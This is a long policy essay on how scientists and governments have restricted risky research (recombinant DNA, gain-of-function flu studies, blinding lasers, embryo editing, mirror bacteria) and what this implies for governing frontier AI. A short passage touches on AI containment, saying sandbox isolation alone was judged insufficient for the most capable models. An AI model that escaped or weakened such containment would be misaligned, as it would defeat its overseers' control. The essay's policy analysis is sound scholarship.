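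Weapons were the most serious omission. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop them, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. This was legally reasonable, but the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The NIH Guidelines were designed to prevent accidents and did nothing about a government that wanted to cause harm, though adding a ban to them would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

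Commercial interest followed almost immediately. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford asked for a review of federal patent policy soon after the Guidelines appeared, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that inventors could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering. Wright has argued that commercial interests, as well as evidence, drove the relaxation of the rules. Those interests may well have affected its speed, especially after 1980. But the Falmouth experts had reached their conclusion about K-12 in 1977, before there was much of an industry, and the evidence was good enough to justify the exemption.

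In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation, and NIH penalised him by restricting his research grants. The NIH committee did not take up the ethical questions its founders had set aside until after this breach. From 1984 it developed guidance for gene therapy and then reviewed proposals one by one. Although it had been set up to deal with laboratory accidents, it proved useful for this work too. Scientists returned to a harder version of these questions decades later, when it became possible to edit human embryos.

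In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed biological weapons and AI as well as containment, so the organisers had evidently taken some of the criticism seriously.

### The city of Cambridge decides

Many scientists worried that ordinary people could not understand the issue well enough to decide on it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in 1976, when Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to do work that required P3 laboratories. The city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research and appointed a review board.

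The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

A group of laypeople reached nearly the same answer as the experts, and the research went ahead with more public consent. The board was helped by having a clear question, several months to answer it, and detailed rules to start from. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in the late 1970s but couldn't agree on how strict to be or whether to override local rules, and passed none. NIH preferred guidelines to a law, partly because it could revise them more easily, as the National Library of Medicine's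 *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People in AI have often looked to Asilomar as a model. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there that produced 23 principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused.

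The number of actors doesn't fully explain the difference, because few companies train frontier models either. It probably mattered more that the biologists who asked for a halt in 1974 were asking it of themselves, while most signers of the 2023 letter didn't run a frontier laboratory. The biologists also named specific experiments and scheduled a meeting to decide what came next, so joining them meant giving up only some work, for several months.

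Academic biologists also could not easily benefit from cheating, because they built their careers on published discoveries and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI company can profit from a model it uses only internally, without telling anyone how it trained the model. This makes a voluntary halt in AI development much harder to verify, especially between rival countries.

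The NIH Guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose the grants that paid for the laboratory. Other federal agencies adopted them too. No government has this power in the same form over frontier AI developers, which mostly use private money, so governments have to rely on other means, such as the EU's power to restrict access to its market. NIH's position also had a drawback, because the agency both promoted and policed the research.

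The clearest argument for having acted early is that NIH already had rules and a committee in place by the time companies wanted to make insulin in bacteria. Companies voluntarily asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit, and 51 of them had registered their safety committees by 1983. They had reasons to cooperate, including the threat of legislation and local bans, but they were joining an existing system rather than resisting a new one. By contrast, AI companies were already competing to sell products when they wrote their first frameworks.

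The biologists' largest advantage was being able to measure the risk and reduce it at the source. They could count how many weakened bacteria survived, feed them to mice, and share the safest strains with every laboratory. Nobody has a comparable way to make an AI model useful inside a laboratory but unable to function outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes resemble physical containment, and in 2026 the company concluded that isolation alone wasn't enough for its most capable models. Scientists at Asilomar had also wanted more than one barrier, and they could add one by weakening the organism itself.

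K-12 also stayed much the same while scientists studied it, so the results of one experiment helped them judge the next. AI developers have to test models that change every few months, and an old result may be little help in judging a new model. NIH exempted most K-12 experiments after the evidence of safety had become stronger, whereas Anthropic loosened its commitments in 2026 while its tests were becoming less able to show that its models were safe.

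## Gain-of-function research on viruses, 2004 to 2026

The rules for recombinant DNA mostly loosened as biologists gathered evidence that the work was safe, but American rules for gain-of-function research have tightened, loosened and tightened again. Since 2012 the government has reviewed this work, stopped paying for it, approved some of it again and then banned funding for the most dangerous kinds.

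Gain-of-function research is the study of microbes or toxins that scientists have altered so that they cause more disease, spread more easily or infect new species. Its usual aims are to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Read literally, the term covers a lot of ordinary biology. A flu virus that grows better in eggs has gained a function, and manufacturers use such viruses to make vaccines.

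The dispute is about a much smaller class of research that may make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly, so that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Supporters argue that if scientists know which changes let a bird virus spread among mammals, health officials can watch for those changes in nature. Critics doubt that officials could do much with the warning and object that the research creates a danger that might never have arisen otherwise.

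### Seven experiments of concern

American experts had described this class of work years before the dispute began, in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee worked after the 2001 anthrax letters, and some experiments had already caused alarm. In one, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals.

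The report named seven "experiments of concern", meaning those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful
- make it spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help someone turn it into a weapon

Scientists planning such an experiment would need approval from their Institutional Biosafety Committee, one of the local bodies that already oversaw recombinant DNA research at about 400 American institutions. The committee that proposed this requirement did not want to prohibit whole areas of research, and it left publication decisions to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board. The government chartered one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in March 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of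 Dual-Use Biological Research*.

In June 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing "dual-use" research, which has a legitimate purpose but could be misused to cause harm. Researchers would assess their own projects first, and their institutions would review any that raised concern. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the government had still not officially responded to the proposal in late 2011.

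### The ferret studies

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent the other to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both teams had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

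Fouchier told a conference that the result of the work was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

These experiments matched at least two items on the Fink list, because they made a virus spread more easily and changed which species it could infect. But the list was a recommendation and the 2007 framework was a proposal, so neither required anyone at NIH to consider the danger before funding the work. The NIH Guidelines of 1976, as updated, covered how to contain an experiment safely but not whether a dangerous result was worth having.

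The special review began only after the papers were submitted to journals, when the editors asked for the board's advice. The viruses already existed by then, and the only decision left was how much to publish. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage.

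The definition for gain-of-function research was good enough seven years before it was needed, but nobody had attached a duty to it. Many of the early AI norms did include a duty, but tied it to a threshold that turned out to be badly defined.

### Two votes

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was the risk of misuse, which the board thought outweighed the benefits to science and public health. The board was less worried, at least at first, about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

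*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over the journals. The board also wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full details, but no system existed to decide who qualified or send them the information. Export controls and freedom-of-information law complicated officials' attempts to build one. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

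The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of the two papers. By then Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

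The board reversed its position partly because the papers had been revised and it had better information about how dangerous the viruses were. Selective release had also proved impractical, so members were choosing between full publication and none. Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directs CIDRAP, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The only binding control on publication came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

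### A moratorium after the experiment

About 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day moratorium on this kind of H5N1 work in January 2012, and it ended up lasting a year. Like the biologists of 1974, they voluntarily halted their own work and kept to the halt. But unlike the biologists, who stopped before most of the experiments they feared, the flu researchers had already done theirs and written up the results.

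The government introduced its policies in stages, during and after the halt. On March 29, 2012, a day before the board's second vote, the United States required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to Akst in *Risky Research Review*. The policy applied to work that agencies could reasonably expect to have one of seven outcomes, most of which closely resembled items on the Fink list.

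In February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their moratorium, officials released two more documents. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes them as a response to the same controversy. One set up a special review of proposals for experiments that might make H5N1 transmissible among mammals. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether the virus could plausibly arise in nature and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. For the first time, reviewers had to ask these questions before a project was funded. The second proposed duties for universities, and the government made them final in September 2014.

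The universities' rules used the same list of 15 agents. The Associated Press's *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that the list omitted the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, though both were fairly new and clearly worrying. A university official told the AP she expected the government to expand the list eventually. The government did so ten years later, after another coronavirus had caused a pandemic.

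### The funding pause and the study it bought

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency discovered that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found old vials of smallpox in an NIH storage room. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes. Imperiale and Casadevall observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to safety.

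On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some MERS scientists were trying to make a version of the virus that would sicken mice, because they needed sick animals to test treatments. Such work changes the species a virus can infect, so it fell under the pause, although a virus adapted to mice isn't necessarily more dangerous to people.

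Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated in 2014 that each year of such flu work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own laboratory that implied an average wait of billions of years. They disagreed about how often staff become infected, whether accident records from other laboratories applied to his, and how well precautions such as vaccinating staff would work. Nobody could test their estimates by experiment without risking a pandemic.

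During the pause, the government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a study of about 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. The firm mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor to support absolute estimates. It found that much gain-of-function work added little to the risk of handling the natural virus, but a few kinds added a lot, especially those that made a virus more transmissible. In May 2016 the board drew on this study to advise that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

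Officials learned more deliberately here than at any other point in this history. They stopped the work, commissioned a study of it, took public advice and then wrote a narrower rule. The process took more than three years, and a scientist whose project turned out to be harmless might reasonably have preferred a quicker answer.

### Three projects in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the process should be more comprehensive and rigorous.

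P3CO dropped the short list of viruses. It applied to work that officials could reasonably expect to create or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development. An agency such as NIH would identify such proposals and refer them to a panel of the department's officials, who would advise whether to fund them.

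By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. In 2018 the department approved two on flu, allowing Kawaoka and Fouchier to resume the kind of work that had started the dispute. The public learned of this only in February 2019, when *Science* reported it. The department did not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel saw few cases because dangerous work was rare or because the agencies weren't referring it.

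The main test of the definition was NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where scientists made hybrids of bat coronaviruses. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH had decided that the work was outside P3CO because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. NIH also concluded that the viruses were too distantly related to the virus behind COVID-19 to have become it. People still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal, but P3CO had the same problem either way. Under the framework, officials had to predict which viruses could cause a pandemic, while scientists were doing the experiments partly to find out.

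In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework gave funders no standard for deciding what they could "reasonably anticipate". The same month, the advisory board recommended that review cover any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, even if it was not one to begin with. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and extending the separate dual-use rules well beyond the 15 listed agents.

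### A policy replaced before it took effect

The White House adopted much of this advice in May 2024. It combined the dual-use rules and P3CO in one policy with two categories of research. The first covered research on a much longer list of agents, which institutions and funders would review. The second covered work that could create or enhance a pandemic pathogen and required approval from a higher level of government. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would bring more studies under review but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

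Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government still wouldn't tell the public much about the projects it reviewed.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, after universities had been given a year to prepare. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States, at least until a new policy existed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some scientists, including Lipsitch, welcomed tighter rules, while several experts called the wording vague and overly broad.

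NIH told the scientists it funded to search their projects by June 30 for work that met the new definition. It paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd choice for a rule about sudden pandemics. NIH also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

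The replacement policy was more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* July 20, 2026, and published it eight days later. It divides the work in two:

- Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund it.
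- Research is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function if it could lead to one of those outcomes and have such consequences. The government may fund it after a single independent body confirms that it doesn't meet the first definition. The body should normally decide within 90 days.

Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall into either group. If approved work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work may lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which scientists say there is nothing to review.

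### Where things stand at the end of 2026

The ban is in force, but much of the system around it is not. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until the agency issues its own requirements and the review body exists. One part of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, and another gave them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and listed no NIH guidance for it.

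So a scientist whose project NIH paused in the summer of 2025 has now waited well over a year to find out whether the work is forbidden. (NIH is also replacing the old recombinant DNA Guidelines, with a draft that covers all biohazards.)

### Why scope keeps going wrong

The outcomes that make research worrying have hardly changed in 22 years. Six of the seven items on the Fink list survive in some form in the 2026 policy. The main exception is turning a microbe into a weapon. The additions include making a population more susceptible to disease and recreating an extinct pathogen. The second addition also followed an experiment, the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus by American scientists.

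What officials kept rewriting was the set of microbes the outcomes applied to, along with what happened to research that met the test:

| Rule | Microbes covered | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 agents | Review by the funding agency |
| 2013 framework | H5N1, later also H7N9 | Special review before funding |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding |
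| 2017 framework (P3CO) | Likely pandemic pathogens | Review by the health department |
| 2024 policy | A longer list, plus anything that might become a pandemic pathogen | Review at one of two levels |
| 2026 policy | Any microbe or toxin that can cause harm | Ban, or independent review |

A scientist can check a list of dangers in a minute, but it contains only those its writers thought of, so the 2014 list omitted SARS and MERS. A broad definition based on consequences can cover a virus that nobody has discovered yet, but a scientist has to predict those consequences to know whether the definition applies. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the latest policy as a move from lists to definitions based on consequences, which in Kaplow's terms is a move from a rule to a standard.

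The new definition is very broad on its face. A "biological agent" includes any microbe that can harm a living thing or cause food or equipment to deteriorate, even bread mould. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the phrase about negative consequences, which covers public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify.

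A broad definition catches more dangerous projects but also requires more reviews of harmless ones, which is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. In a hypothetical example, the government funds 5,000 projects on microbes, and ten of them could start a pandemic if something went wrong. A broad definition flags all ten and a tenth of the harmless projects (499), so only about one flagged project in 51 is dangerous. A narrow definition flags four dangerous projects and two harmless ones, so most of the reviews are worthwhile, but it misses six dangerous projects.

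If flagging a project leads to a three-month review, the broad definition is probably better, since catching six more possible pandemics is worth delaying 499 projects. If it leads to a ban, the country loses 499 useful projects, some of which might have produced treatments. A ban therefore needs a narrower definition than a mild consequence such as a review.

The text of the 2026 policy follows this logic, requiring review for the broader group and banning the narrower one. But the review body was supposed to come first and didn't. Until it is operating, a project merely suspected of being dangerous stays paused, which for the scientist is much the same as a ban. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that shutting down such broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, thought the policy could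 turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Even "gain" is hard to define without a point of comparison. In 2022, scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of the original strain of the virus that causes COVID-19 and the milder Omicron strain. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice in their experiment, compared with 100 percent for the original strain and none for Omicron. The university said the work was not gain-of-function research, while NIH asked why nobody had consulted it first.

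The policy also controls research through federal money, so most of it doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own experiments. The government acknowledges that changing this would require new legislation. Purely computational research is exempt too, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, a scientist who uses software to design a new microbe falls under the policy only when proposing to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

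### The cost of rewriting

The case against rewriting the rules so often is that it repeatedly interrupts research. In 2010, a scientist studying how bird flu might spread among mammals needed no special approval. Researchers in the field agreed to stop this work in January 2012 and resumed a year later under a new federal review. Federal funding stopped in October 2014, became available again in December 2017 under another review, and stopped again in May 2025. The three halts cover about 69 of the 179 months since the first one began, or almost two fifths of the time, not counting the wait for approval between them.

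Nobody can plan a doctoral thesis, let alone a career, around policy that changes this often. The changes served the public no better. In 2018 the government privately approved experiments that some people thought unacceptably dangerous. In 2026 it banned them, over the objections of people who thought them valuable, without any public finding that the earlier reviewers had been wrong. In *H5N1* (2014), Ehrlich, a retired judge, wrote that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. That remains true, although the government has since adopted six more policies or pauses.

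Supporters of early rules can argue that much of this was avoidable. If the government had adopted the 2007 framework, someone would have had to review the ferret studies before they produced anything to publish. The reviewer might have approved them anyway, but the debate would have been about a proposal, which a funder can change or refuse, and the later rules could have developed from a process that scientists already knew.

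The opposing argument is that officials could not have drawn a workable boundary in 2007 because they didn't yet know which cases would be hard. Imperiale and Casadevall judged in 2015 that the idea of dual use had failed to identify, as intended, the research that needed extra scrutiny. It took the MERS studies to show that a ban on changing a virus's host range would block useful work on treatments. It took the Gryphon study to separate the few risky kinds of experiment from the rest, and the Wuhan experiments to expose the weakness of judging a project by what its starting virus was known to do.

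This argument is convincing about where to draw the boundary, but much less so about the duty to report and review experiments. The Fink committee needed only a few alarming examples to write a list that has lasted two decades. Deciding which experiments on the list were harmless enough to exempt took far longer and depended on seeing real proposals. A reporting and review duty could have started with the crude list in 2007 and added exemptions as cases came in, which is roughly what NIH did with recombinant DNA once it had a working procedure for revision.

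The causes of the later changes also suggest that not all of them came from learning. Unrelated laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause. A pandemic of disputed origin drove the changes of 2023 and 2024, and a new president discarded the 2024 policy before anyone had used it. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, but that does little to stop a new government from replacing it, as happened to P3CO and the 2024 policy.

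Replacing a whole policy also discards the exceptions people learned to make under the old one. In 2014 NIH found that a broad halt covered MERS research that patients might need, and it exempted those projects. P3CO then covered only pathogens capable of uncontrollable spread, which prevented a similar mistake. The 2025 order had no such limit, and about 20 tuberculosis projects stopped.

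## Bans agreed before use: blinding lasers, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

The ferret studies were finished before American officials had a binding rule for them. In three other cases, people tried to forbid something before anyone had done it, or at least before anyone depended on it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, scientists set conditions for editing human embryos in 2015, and biologists have been trying since 2024 to prevent anyone from building mirror bacteria. These should be the strongest cases for the ex ante view.

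### A weapon close to production

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments were unaware of such weapons and thought they were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the negotiations that followed.

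Laser weapons existed before the ban. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that American troops took two prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War, one for an armoured vehicle and one hand-held, but did not use them. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

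Lasers may even have blinded someone in battle before the ban. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier who lost the sight of one eye in 1991 after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC considered him one of the first known victims. The ban was therefore early only in the sense that no army relied on these weapons yet, though several had worked on them.

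Between 1989 and 1991, without waiting for blinding lasers to be used in war, the ICRC held four meetings with specialists in lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. Some governments argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. This is good evidence that norms can be written before the practices they govern exist, because the rule-writers could learn most of what they needed from laboratories and hospitals.

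But many governments began to care about a ban only when the Chinese and American laser weapons were nearly on sale. In January 1995, the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any ban. Human Rights Watch then published details of the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon changed its position on September 1, three weeks before the treaty conference opened in Vienna.

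### What the protocol banned and what it left legal

The conference adopted the protocol on October 13, 1995. It prohibits using any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is its only purpose in combat or one of several. It also prohibits transferring such weapons to anyone.

The mention of several purposes removed an ambiguity in the word "specifically". France had understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding weapon with a second use. The United States said it intended to include weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC urged delegates to write that into the text.

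The definition of blindness was less successful. Delegates defined it as eyesight worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. A specialist told them that this scale measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. They kept the scale because it was the only internationally recognised measure, but added a description in words.

The ban left a lot legal. Armies had to take feasible precautions against blinding people, but they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. They could also use lasers to attack optical equipment. Doswald-Beck pointed out that a laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars but blinds the person holding them, and argued that nobody could honestly call this accidental. Countries could also keep making the banned weapons.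 Ten countries wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

The protocol has worked well despite these gaps. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that October, and Norinco appeared to withdraw its product. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol, and no army is known to have made blinding a regular method of war. One weak point is that armies do use "dazzlers", lasers meant to blind people only temporarily, which can cause permanent damage at shorter distances.

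It is hard to know how much of this success is due to the ban. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, judged that blinding lasers had limited military value, so armies gave up little. Still, the US Army had wanted the weapon enough to take it to full-scale production, which the negotiations helped to stop. The case shows that an early ban can work against a weapon of modest value, but it is weaker evidence that a ban would work against a technology that armies or companies badly want.

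### The conditions for editing embryos

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change to descendants. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA.

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the summit's organising committee. The committee's statement called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee said scientists could edit embryos in the laboratory but should not use them to start a pregnancy.

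The forbidden act was easy to recognise, but the conditions for permitting it were much less clear because the statement did not specify how anyone would establish a societal consensus or who would announce it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies described strict conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable, which a scientist eager to go ahead could read as encouragement.

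In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Foong (2025) explains in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to HIV. The father had HIV, but doctors could already reliably prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

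Scientists almost universally condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Apart from a third child from the same project, nobody has credibly reported another such birth, so the norm seems to have survived even though it failed to prevent the first breach.

### Calls for a moratorium, and start-ups

In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable editing. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 moratorium. Baltimore disagreed because he thought a moratorium would be too rigid for a position that needed to change with the science. He and Berg had worked together at Asilomar, so people with experience of the same early norm can evidently still disagree about a later moratorium.

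In May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They reaffirmed it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to companies that wanted to commercialise the technology. Many of the organisations' members use gene editing to treat existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work, so part of the industry has a reason to defend the norm.

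Undark (2026) names three start-ups that were considering embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive's founder raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Palmgren noted in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (2025) that neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics had disclosed which diseases it would target.

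Supporters of reopening the question argue that editing could permanently remove a serious disease from a family, and that the tools are better than they were in 2018. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR that the company would start with mice and move on to primates, human cells and finally human embryos. The company hoped the results would persuade regulators (Michigan Public, 2025). It shut down in March 2026.

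Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that the practice should wait at least another ten years because there is little medical need for it, nobody has shown it to be safe, and the ethical questions remain open. One danger is mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have doctors test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Testing can't help the few couples whose embryos would all be affected, so they have the best claim to an exception.

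The start-ups are a better test of the norm than He Jiankui was, because they have money and patience. So far they have talked about changing the rules rather than evading them, which suggests the norm still has some force.

### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed form of every such molecule. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread with little to stop it and cause severe infections in people, animals and plants.

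In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

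The group judged that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. It recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to make them and that governments consider outlawing such attempts. It also wanted to prevent anyone from making certain components, such as a complete mirror genome, and to review the restrictions regularly as science advanced. It recommended no new limits on making mirror molecules for research and medicine.

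Nearly two years later, mirror life still does not exist. Scientists might be able to create it in the next ten to thirty years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). The biologists' norm therefore predates the thing it governs, as do the upper levels of Anthropic's first policy. Unlike Anthropic, the biologists left no details to fill in later, because their rule is simply not to create mirror life.

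### What people have agreed since 2024

The warning has won a lot of support but little binding law. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, describes most of the early follow-up:

- Several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life.
- Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary conference signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.
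- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

In a brief published by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board also urged governments to set policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. But as of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium of its own. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed because he considered a rule against research aimed directly at creating mirror life "a simple ask".

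*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said the same month that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true, since a stated goal may be old or inactive, but outsiders would have trouble telling an inactive goal from an active one.

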